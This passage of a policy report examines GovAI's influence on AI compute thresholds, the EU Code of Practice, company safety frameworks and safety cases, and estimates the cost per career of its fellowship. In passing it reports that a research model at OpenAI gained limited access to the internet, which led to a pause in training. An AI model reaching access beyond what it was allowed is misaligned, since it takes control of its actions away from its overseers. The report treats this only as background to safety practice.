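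There is no sign that anyone from GovAI helped to write the order, but RAND staff did. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote a letter to RAND, published by the committee (2024), citing a Politico report that RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section containing the threshold. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations a senior RAND official had given Congress the month before. He was attacking the order and had reason to exaggerate outside influence, but in the letter he does not accuse GovAI of taking part. Lennart Heim, who later led RAND's research on compute, still gave GovAI as his affiliation in 2024.

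Others had also proposed thresholds. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that an international authority oversee projects above some level of capability or computing power. Yoshua Bengio cited GovAI's paper in Senate testimony that July, and it was cited again in House testimony in December, after the order.

GovAI also points out that its researchers had written about the "Know-Your-Customer" rules the government was exploring, which would make cloud companies check who rents their chips. That claim is weaker, because the section of Biden's order on cloud companies built on an executive order Donald Trump issued in January 2021, which already dealt with foreign customers' identities. Biden's order added reporting on foreigners' large training runs.

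The most likely account is that the 2023 paper helped the drafters describe which models were dangerous, and perhaps choose a number. If so, GovAI's influence came through the paper itself, which people outside GovAI brought to the White House.

### The lower European threshold

European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five weeks after Biden's order, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to show that the model is safe despite its size.

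The case for GovAI's influence on the EU AI Act's compute threshold is much weaker. GovAI's example threshold was ten times higher than the Act's, and the Americans had already adopted a threshold. GovAI reports that its study of open models came up in the negotiations, but that study addressed a different question. Heim and Koessler's detailed case for thresholds appeared in 2024, too late to have caused either the American or the European rule. They also disagreed with part of the Act, which counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for the main training run. They thought this impractical because many companies may fine-tune the same model.

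The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations was a tenth of the American one. The compute used for leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so they would reach the lower threshold roughly 20 months sooner. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that reaching the European threshold cost about $10 million, a tenth of the American figure. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also projects that the lower threshold will cover more models, with a median forecast of 165 past 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 past 10^26.

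### Did the thresholds help?

Sara Hooker, one of the best-known critics of compute thresholds, was one of the 2023 paper's 24 authors. The paper stated that not all of them endorsed every claim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her later view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers can give a model dangerous abilities while staying below the threshold, either by training a small model to imitate a large one or by improving a finished model with little extra compute.

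Heim and Koessler replied that a threshold should only select models for closer inspection, and tests would then determine which safeguards a model needs. This is a good answer to the complaint that some large models are harmless, because their developers would mainly lose the time spent on tests. It is a weaker answer to the opposite complaint, that some dangerous models fall below the threshold and are never inspected. They cited estimates that improvements made after training can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, which can exceed the gap between the European and American thresholds. They still expected such improvements to be too small to move a model ahead by several generations.

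Developers have since found that models often do better if they use more computing power while answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), which GovAI lists among its own work, warns that this could stop the approach from working, because a model trained below the threshold might match one above it. Regulators could add a second, lower threshold for systems that use a lot of compute in operation, but a model's legal status would then depend on how people use it, which a regulator cannot know before release.

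Other critics thought thresholds would do harm. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* quotes the investor Ben Horowitz asking what would happen if curing cancer required a model of 10^26 operations. Biden's order required reports but set no limit on size, so it would not have stopped anyone from building such a model. Cruz objected that the order protected established developers and let officials monitor companies. GovAI's researchers had raised similar worries. The 2023 paper warned that companies might capture their regulators and that licences could concentrate power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), another paper with GovAI authors, also warned about centralised control.

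The American threshold probably did little good or harm. By July 2024, nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. The European threshold has had more effect, because models had already crossed it when the law came into force.

### What the revocation cost

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A donor who had funded only that policy would have got a reporting rule that ended before many models were large enough for it to cover.

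The compute threshold outlasted Biden's order. It remained in EU law, which a US president cannot repeal. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 the state adopted SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" as Biden's order. The wording was copied from the order, which therefore influenced American law even after its repeal.

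This history is a stronger argument against relying on executive orders than against backing policies, because a statute is harder to undo, though also harder to pass. The history also gives some support to funding people, because a specialist can take a rejected idea to another government, or drop it if the technology has changed. But no GovAI alumnus is known to have taken the threshold to California.

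Federal policy also returned to advanced models, this time through cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026, which tells agencies to assess how such models might help attackers and defenders in cyberspace. Officials need specialists for that work too, and someone who knows how to test a model would be more useful to them than someone who has only learned to defend the 10^26 compute threshold.

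### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how to do so. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI provides that detail. Signing it is voluntary, but following it gives developers a recognised way to show that they are obeying the law.

The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write the code, and nearly a thousand participants, including companies, researchers and campaigners, could comment. Three working groups dealt with systemic risk and had nine chairs and vice-chairs in total. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal risk management, under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the former British official, was a vice-chair of another group.

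Vice-chairs could propose duties, choose the wording, and decide which comments to accept, but they could not change the 10^25 threshold or add a duty without a basis in the Act. The Commission and the member states also had to approve the result, and a text that most large companies refused to sign would have been much less useful. Anderljung therefore had real but shared power over details, and there is no public record of who wrote which clause.

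The experts published the final text in July 2025, after three drafts. Its chapter on safety and security requires a company to:

- write a framework that explains how it will assess and manage severe risks, and keep it up to date;
- examine at least four dangers, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation;
- set levels of risk in advance and decide whether the risk from each model is acceptable;
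- give the AI Office a report on each model, with the reasons for releasing it;
- bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions;
- make named parts of the company responsible for managing, monitoring and checking the risks;
- report serious incidents, within two days if they disrupt critical infrastructure.

Several of these duties resemble earlier GovAI work. The 2023 paper had already proposed risk assessments, outside scrutiny, release decisions based on those assessments, and monitoring after release. It also suggested internal audit, which the code lists as one way to check a company's risk management. Heim and Koessler had urged the code's future drafters to tie safeguards to test results instead of compute, and the final text largely does so.

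The code also takes a middle course between principles and rules, an approach GovAI had studied. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Freund, Anderljung and three colleagues, compared broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe, with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a particular test procedure. It favoured starting closer to principles and making requirements more specific as regulators learned what worked. The code mostly specifies what a company's framework must cover and lets the company set its own risk levels.

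These ideas did not come from GovAI alone. Banks had long separated the people who take risks from those who check them, and several AI companies had already published their own frameworks. But a GovAI researcher had written about these questions before helping to draft the answers. The researcher seems to have mattered more than any one paper, because a vice-chair had to adapt general ideas to a particular law, under time pressure, while hundreds of people objected. Dafoe thought tacit knowledge mattered most in this kind of work.

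The code is weaker evidence for the training programmes, because Anderljung was a long-serving member of staff when he took the role, rather than a former fellow or alumnus. GovAI says other researchers gave the Commission expert opinions on the scope of the Act. It says one of them, Alan Chan, has also contributed to a separate code on telling people when they are dealing with AI.

By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed.

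Other critics thought the code demanded too little. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained that the third draft made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Under the final text, companies have to consider such risks, but only the four listed dangers always require a full assessment. This choice fits the complaint that people from GovAI's field draw attention to catastrophes at the expense of present harms, although only one of the nine experts came from GovAI.

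Many signatories were already doing much of what the code commits them to, so signing it may have changed their behaviour very little at first. It matters more when a company wants to drop a safeguard it adopted voluntarily, because the company must then justify the decision to a regulator that has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's own plan for dangerous models. It lists abilities that would cause concern, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets out what the company will do if a model acquires them.

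GovAI did not invent AI companies' safety frameworks. The testing organisation now called METR promoted the idea, and Anthropic published the first prominent example in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris.

GovAI had helped to show that experts agreed on what safety practices AI companies should follow. In 2023 its researchers surveyed specialists from companies, universities and civil society and received 51 responses. Anderljung and colleagues report that 97% thought companies should keep testing models for dangerous abilities after release, and 93% thought they should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. GovAI says the results circulated widely among officials in Britain and the EU. But the survey recorded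 opinions that respondents already held, and some of them worked for the companies concerned.

GovAI's larger contribution came after the Seoul promises. In 2024, its researchers published a rubric for grading frameworks from A to F, with criteria such as whether the framework would keep risks low, whether the company was likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could check. They also gave some companies private feedback. In November 2024, three months before the Paris summit, GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute held a conference on the frameworks. GovAI reports 100 participants from companies, universities and civil society, and 51 accepted papers.

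About a dozen companies had published frameworks by early 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how many clauses changed because of GovAI. A conference lets the people who write these frameworks compare them, which can spread good ideas but can also help companies settle on standards they all find comfortable.

Dafoe is a better example of an alumnus's influence, because his team at Google DeepMind produced one of the first frameworks, though others at the company shared the work and rivals had published theirs earlier. The frameworks have probably done some good by making companies test for dangers they might otherwise have ignored, but a company can rewrite its own promises. The EU code and SB 53 now limit that freedom by turning parts of a voluntary practice into law.

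### Safety cases

A safety case goes further than a framework by presenting a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs. Other researchers had proposed them for advanced AI by March 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute was working on them before GovAI published its main papers that autumn.

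Marie Buhl, then at GovAI, and four co-authors explained how an AI developer could write a safety case and what still had to happen before such documents could guide important decisions. GovAI researchers and the institute then wrote a template for a "cyber inability argument". The developer first lists the ways a model could help an attacker. It then chooses test tasks that should be easier than the real attacks, and has skilled testers try to get the model to do them. If the model fails, the developer argues that the model could not carry out the real attacks either, and so adds little risk.

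The argument is sound only if every step holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three claims has a 95% chance of being true: the list of attacks is complete, the test tasks are easier, and the testers got the model to perform at its best. If these chances are independent, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Writing the steps down shows a reviewer where to look for mistakes, though it does not make the model safer.

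This argument also works only while models are bad at hacking. The developer of a model like Anthropic's Mythos needs a different argument, for example that its safeguards will stop attackers from using the model's hacking abilities.

Google DeepMind added safety cases to its framework in February 2025, requiring one before the general release of a model that had reached a critical level of capability. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, along with reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and again before release. It had paused training of its most capable models that September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

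The timing suggests that OpenAI acted because of its own scare. It could have found a method in several places, including GovAI's papers, and nobody has shown which one it used. Still, this is roughly what the field's donors hoped for in 2020, that researchers would work out an idea early and a company under pressure would find it ready to use. Buhl's later move to the British institute may prove more useful than the papers, because it put someone who knew the method inside a body that tests the companies' models.

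Safety cases can also do harm if people trust them too easily. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the document had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. An AI company has an even stronger motive to conclude that its system is safe, since it usually writes the case shortly before a release that could be very profitable. Outside reviewers with the power to delay the release would reduce this risk, but OpenAI's rule leaves the final decision with OpenAI.

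## How much of this the funding caused

No published study appears to compare GovAI's fellows with similar people it turned away, so it is unknown how many alumni careers exist because of GovAI. The public figures come from GovAI's own surveys, in which former fellows say the programme helped them a great deal, and from its career records, which show that most of them work in AI governance a year later. A donor also needs to know what the same people would have done without GovAI, and who would have had their jobs.

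### What GovAI has published

In 2024 GovAI ran its first comprehensive alumni survey. The average respondent estimated that the three-month fellowship had sped up their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. Respondents also thought the contacts they made had helped their careers considerably. GovAI did not report a sample size, response rate or definition of impact.

Without those details, an average of 50% is hard to interpret. If nine out of ten respondents put their gain at 10% and the tenth put it at 410%, the average would still be 50%. If only half of the alumni replied and the others had gained nothing, the average for all alumni would be 25%. The two estimates may also overlap, because starting a year earlier would itself add to a person's impact.

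GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, a 2026 job advertisement, cites the latest alumni survey and puts the gain in impact at around 40%. This doesn't necessarily mean the fellowship became less useful, since different people may have replied or GovAI may have changed the question. According to the same advertisement, around 90% of participants are very likely to recommend the fellowship and think it did much more for their long-term career than what they would otherwise have done. This comparison is the closest GovAI has come to publishing a counterfactual, and it relies entirely on the fellows' own opinion.

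The claim that about 60% of alumni were in longer-term AI governance jobs a year after the fellowship is more solid, because an outsider could in principle check where people work. But GovAI does not say how many alumni the figure covers, which years they come from or how it treats people it could not trace. It also does not define "longer-term". A one-year Research Scholar post at GovAI itself might count, and so might a job that a fellow had before the programme, as some of those in Washington did.

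In one respect, the 60% figure is too low for a donor who cares about AI risk in general, because GovAI counts alumni who went into other kinds of AI safety work in the remaining 40%.

### Why fellows might have succeeded anyway

Many of the people GovAI selects would probably have done well without it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) raises the same doubt about MATS, a research-training programme, where 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated are also the most likely to have found another way into the field. A programme may therefore have a high placement rate because it chooses people well, whether or not it taught them anything.

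Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its strongest applicants would have taken a better offer if they'd had one. That is a reasonable answer for the day they applied, but some of them might have got the same job six months later. Kidd describes the main aim of MATS as getting talented people into the field faster. GovAI's survey also fits that description, since a one-year acceleration implies that the average respondent expected to enter the field eventually.

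Respondents cannot know what career they would have had otherwise, and people who enjoyed a programme may give it too much credit. One former ERA Fellowship participant thought it "highly likely" that they would not have their current job without the programme. This could well be true, but they might otherwise have a similar job elsewhere.

When someone attends several programmes, each can claim credit for their later career. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Clay collected the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, mostly from LinkedIn. Of the 118 from GovAI, 24 (20.3%) had done at least one other fellowship. Fifteen had done one before GovAI and 12 afterwards, including three who did both.

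Clay also counted direct moves, in either direction, between GovAI and other programmes: 13 with ERA, nine with IAPS, and seven with the Talos Network, which trains people for European AI policy. That makes 29 moves, but the main table has only 24 people, so some people may have moved more than once, or the two counts may follow different rules. The data also omit anyone who leaves a fellowship off their profile. Clay estimated that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni.

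ERA highlights 27 of its alumni, four of whom it lists as working at GovAI. ERA can count those four as placements, and GovAI can count whatever they do next. ERA also lists a Tom Reed at the UK AI Security Institute, and a Tom Reed became a GovAI Research Scholar in 2025. If they are the same person, at least two programmes can take credit for the same career.

About four in five of the GovAI profiles show no other fellowship, however, so most alumni did not simply move from one fellowship to another. A second fellowship is not always a waste, either; one reader compared it to a student doing several internships before choosing an employer.

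The surge in hiring and interest after ChatGPT's launch makes comparisons over time unreliable. A fellow who joined an AI safety institute in 2024 might have applied after reading the news, even without the fellowship. GovAI probably made more difference to each person in the early years, when hardly any other training existed, than it does now. But the surge also made people who were already trained more useful.

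### Whether somebody else would have filled the job

A programme adds little if the employer would otherwise have hired somebody equally good. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on this. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came closest, reporting 15 cases in which an employer hired a candidate it had not otherwise been considering.

How much the funding caused depends on how scarce good candidates are. A reader commenting on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* described employers with 300 to 500 applicants for each position, many of them about as capable as the person hired. In that market, a fellowship may affect which good candidate gets the job without improving the work. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone, while the field remained short of senior mentors, managers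 and grantmakers.

Policy work may be different. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what employers said they needed, describes the routes into policy and governance as less robust than those into technical research. GovAI's screening is also useful in itself when jobs attract many applicants. An employer with 400 applications can start with the few people who have already passed several rounds of tests and spent three months under supervision. Thomas-Walters accepted this point when readers raised it, and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person.

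Evidence from MATS suggests that some of the benefit is of this kind. In a 2025 survey, 32 alumni said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference (MATS, 2026). Better skills make the whole field more capable, while a better CV mostly helps its owner get ahead of other applicants, though it also helps the employer if it accurately reflects the applicant's ability.

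### A rough cost per career

GovAI has not published a cost per career, so this estimate uses its other figures. GovAI hosted 36 fellows in 2024. If 60% of them, or about 22, settled in the field, dividing all $6.07 million that GovAI spent that year among them gives about $281,000 per career. If two-thirds of those fellows would have settled in the field anyway, the cost is about $843,000 for each career that GovAI caused.

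| Share of the 22 careers that GovAI caused | Cost of each, charging all spending | Cost of each, charging a quarter of spending |
|---|---|---|
| All | $281,000 | $70,000 |
| Half | $562,000 | $141,000 |
| A third | $843,000 | $211,000 |
| A tenth | $2.81 million | $703,000 |

Counting all the spending overstates the cost because the money also paid for research, advice to governments, 14 Research Scholars and the legal work of becoming independent. The quarter is a guess, since GovAI's accounts do not separate training from research. The 2025 figures give a similar result, even though that year's spending included fitting out a new office. With 81 fellows and $11.9 million of spending, the cost is about $245,000 a career, or $735,000 if GovAI caused a third of those careers.

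The estimate also leaves out the pay fellows may give up by forgoing better-paid work for three months, the time outside supervisors give, and what other programmes may have spent training the same people. It leaves out applicants' time too. If each of the 9,700 people who applied in 2024 spent only two hours on it, that adds up to about 11 years of full-time work. If employers had an equally good candidate in reserve for half of the careers GovAI caused, the cost of each real addition to the field would double from $843,000 to about $1.7 million.

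On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the benefit of speeding up careers that would have happened anyway. If all 36 fellows really gained a year, GovAI produced 36 extra years of work in 2024, at about $169,000 per year of work, counting everything it spent. Fellows who left the field shouldn't count towards that gain, but ignoring it altogether undervalues a programme whose main effect may be to speed careers up.

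Whether $843,000 is expensive depends on how long people stay. It comes to $84,000 a year, on top of the salary the employer pays, for someone who stays ten years, and $281,000 a year for someone who leaves after three. Some donors would pay either amount for a good adviser to a government writing its first AI law, but not for one more applicant in a crowded field.

The costs in the table differ by a factor of 40, so they cannot show whether the fellowship is good value. GovAI could narrow the range a good deal by publishing what the fellowship costs. The share of careers the fellowship caused is harder to find out.

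### What other fellowships report

| Programme | Published result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | About 60% | Longer-term AI governance jobs a year after the fellowship |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 61% | Full-time work on AI safety within five months |
| MATS alumni survey, 2025 | 83–100%, depending on the cohort | Respondents at an AI safety organisation |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Alumni who went on to work in AI safety or security |
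| BlueDot Impact | 25% | Graduates in "impactful roles" within six months |
| ERA | 27 names, from more than 200 fellows | Alumni whom ERA chose to highlight |

The two results near 60% measure different things. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers scholars who stayed on after the main programme. A third of them were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a doctorate and 6% worked at technical safety organisations. GovAI would count the doctoral students, and perhaps the independent researchers, in its other 40%. The percentages are also consistent with a group of 18 people, in which one person changes the result by almost six points.

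MATS's higher figures come from a survey that 123 alumni chose to answer. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, so it treats the results as an upper bound. The same analysis gives 83–100% in its table but 50–80% or more in its summary, which suggests that MATS had not settled on a definition.

The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports an earlier MATS survey with a response rate of 46%. It says that 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first interview. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. MATS also reported that 78% of respondents thought their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme. This combined figure sounds stronger than it is, because "possibly" is a weak answer. Still, MATS publishes enough for readers to see these weaknesses, whereas GovAI gives only the headline numbers.

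LASR Labs, which trains technical researchers, gives its 90% figure only in recruitment posts. BlueDot, which teaches online courses, does not define what it counts as an impactful role. IAPS's published biographies do not cover how the fellowship later affected its fellows. A useful measure of Horizon's placements in government offices and think tanks would be how many fellows stay after the funding ends.

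Thomas-Walters looked at 17 programmes, including MATS, ERA and Horizon but not GovAI or IAPS. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. GovAI's gaps are therefore normal for the field, which is a problem for anyone who funds several of these programmes.

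Clay's quick analysis has the only figure based on one standard across many programmes. It found that about 80% of alumni of the nine fellowships were still working in AI safety. Clay extracted the data partly with AI tools, used judgement to decide who counted, and called the result directional. The figure is not comparable to GovAI's 60%, because AI safety is broader than AI governance and people who leave the field have less reason to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn.

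### What donors and outsiders have concluded

The early donors liked GovAI, but they relied on their own judgement rather than on evaluations. Asya Bergal recommended the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 grant without trying to estimate how many of GovAI's alumni would have done the same work anyway. Open Philanthropy based its 2020 grant on a committee's combined opinions. Both funders were close to the field and knew some of the people involved, which helped them judge quality but made them less independent. Later opinions seem to have been more mixed, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators were split in 2025, though some may have held back only because GovAI already had a large funder.

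In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy's early view of AI and its investments in field-building "seem very prescient in hindsight". AI did become important much sooner than most people expected, but choosing the right subject early does not prove that the grants caused the careers that followed. Berger's examples of success were graduates of four research programmes (MATS, Astra, LASR Labs and ERA), including one who had won a best-paper award. These examples show that the graduates did good work, but not what they would have done without the money.

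Coefficient Giving, the funder, may know more than it has published. Kidd said it had done several detailed internal investigations of MATS, and expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. If it has studied GovAI this way, outsiders cannot check the method or the result.

In late 2020 the same funder surveyed about 200 people who did longtermist work or were interested in it, asking what had drawn them in and helped them. The funder or its advisers had picked most of the people invited. The survey was a sensible way to learn which experiences successful people remember as important, but it cannot show how many others had the same experiences and then went into something else. It also took place before almost all of GovAI's growth.

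Other donors' choices offer very little further evidence. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth just over $1 million in total, none of them to GovAI. The grants paid for tests of AI models and for coordination among organisations, and one went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which has hired a former GovAI scholar. Founders Pledge was looking for urgent gaps, so leaving out a well-funded training programme was not a judgement of its quality.

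No independent evaluation of GovAI's programmes appears to be public. Of the programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit, only AI Safety Camp, which had never had a grant from a major funder, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd thought it did so because it was struggling to raise money. If that is right, GovAI has had little reason to do the same, because its main funder kept funding it without an assessment.

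### A better test

Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) ran a much better test on other fellowships in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*. They studied 2,141 applicants to four American public-service programmes, including the Presidential Management Fellows Program, and compared fellows with finalists who received no offer or no placement. They used public professional profiles to follow careers for up to ten years before the application and nine years after it.

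Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. For example, if the share of fellows working in government rises from 10% to 60%, while the share of finalists rises from 8% to 28%, the estimated effect is 50 minus 20, or 30 percentage points. The subtraction removes any constant difference between the groups, and any hiring boom that affected both equally. This would solve much of the problem that ChatGPT creates for GovAI's figures.

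The actual estimate was also 30 percentage points in the year after the fellowship. The gap then shrank but remained statistically significant for at least eight years after the programme began. Fellows were no more likely than finalists to have any job, so the programmes changed where people worked. Finalists more often went into universities, consulting, law or other private companies. But 57% of finalists also worked in government at some point, so a fellowship can't be credited with every fellow who ends up there.

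If GovAI's effect were also 30 percentage points, it would have caused half of the careers counted in its 60%, at a cost of about $562,000 each if all of its 2024 spending is included. The true effect could easily be smaller. Fellows in the American programmes work inside government for one or two years, and some agencies can then hire them directly. GovAI's fellows spend three months at a non-profit and usually have to find a job afterwards. Linos and colleagues measured only employment, so their results do not show whether the fellows improved government.

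GovAI could run a similar study cheaply. It already scores candidates on tests and interviews, knows who narrowly missed a place, and keeps a database of alumni careers. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff, using public sources to check who works full-time in the field 18 months later. A programme should publish its definition of success before anyone sees the data, and the people classifying the jobs should not know who was accepted. GovAI would also need consent or another legal basis to use old application data for this purpose.

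The comparison assumes that the two groups were about equally promising. Some evidence suggests that selectors cannot make fine distinctions between candidates. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who looked back at 60 junior researchers and found that the two best performers were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". A reader who had assessed hundreds of candidates for another programme disagreed about the strongest candidates, but accepted that the last person admitted and the first one rejected are usually very similar.

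Small cohorts are a bigger obstacle. Suppose 60% of fellows and 40% of near-misses end up in the field. With 36 people in each group, the margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 23 points, so the result would be consistent with GovAI having no effect. With 217 in each group, roughly GovAI's intake for 2024 to 2026, the margin falls to about 9 points. GovAI has only recently grown large enough for a useful study of its own. The fairest comparison would use only the fellows who barely got in, which would require pooling several years or programmes.

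Such a study would provide little evidence about the very best fellows, who may account for most of the impact. Thomas-Walters replies that they are also the most likely to succeed without help. This seems right for getting a job, but less clearly for founding an organisation or choosing a subject as well as Lennart Heim did. Admitting some equally good candidates by lottery would give clearer evidence, but Kidd objected that at MATS, volunteer mentors choose whom to work with and there is too little time to experiment. A study of past applicants avoids both problems.

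Many people whom GovAI narrowly rejects will go to ERA, IAPS or another fellowship instead. Comparing them with GovAI's fellows would measure what GovAI adds over the next-best programme, which is what a donor choosing between the two needs to know. A funder that pays for most of these programmes needs to know what they achieve together, so it would have to follow applicants who never found a place in any fellowship.
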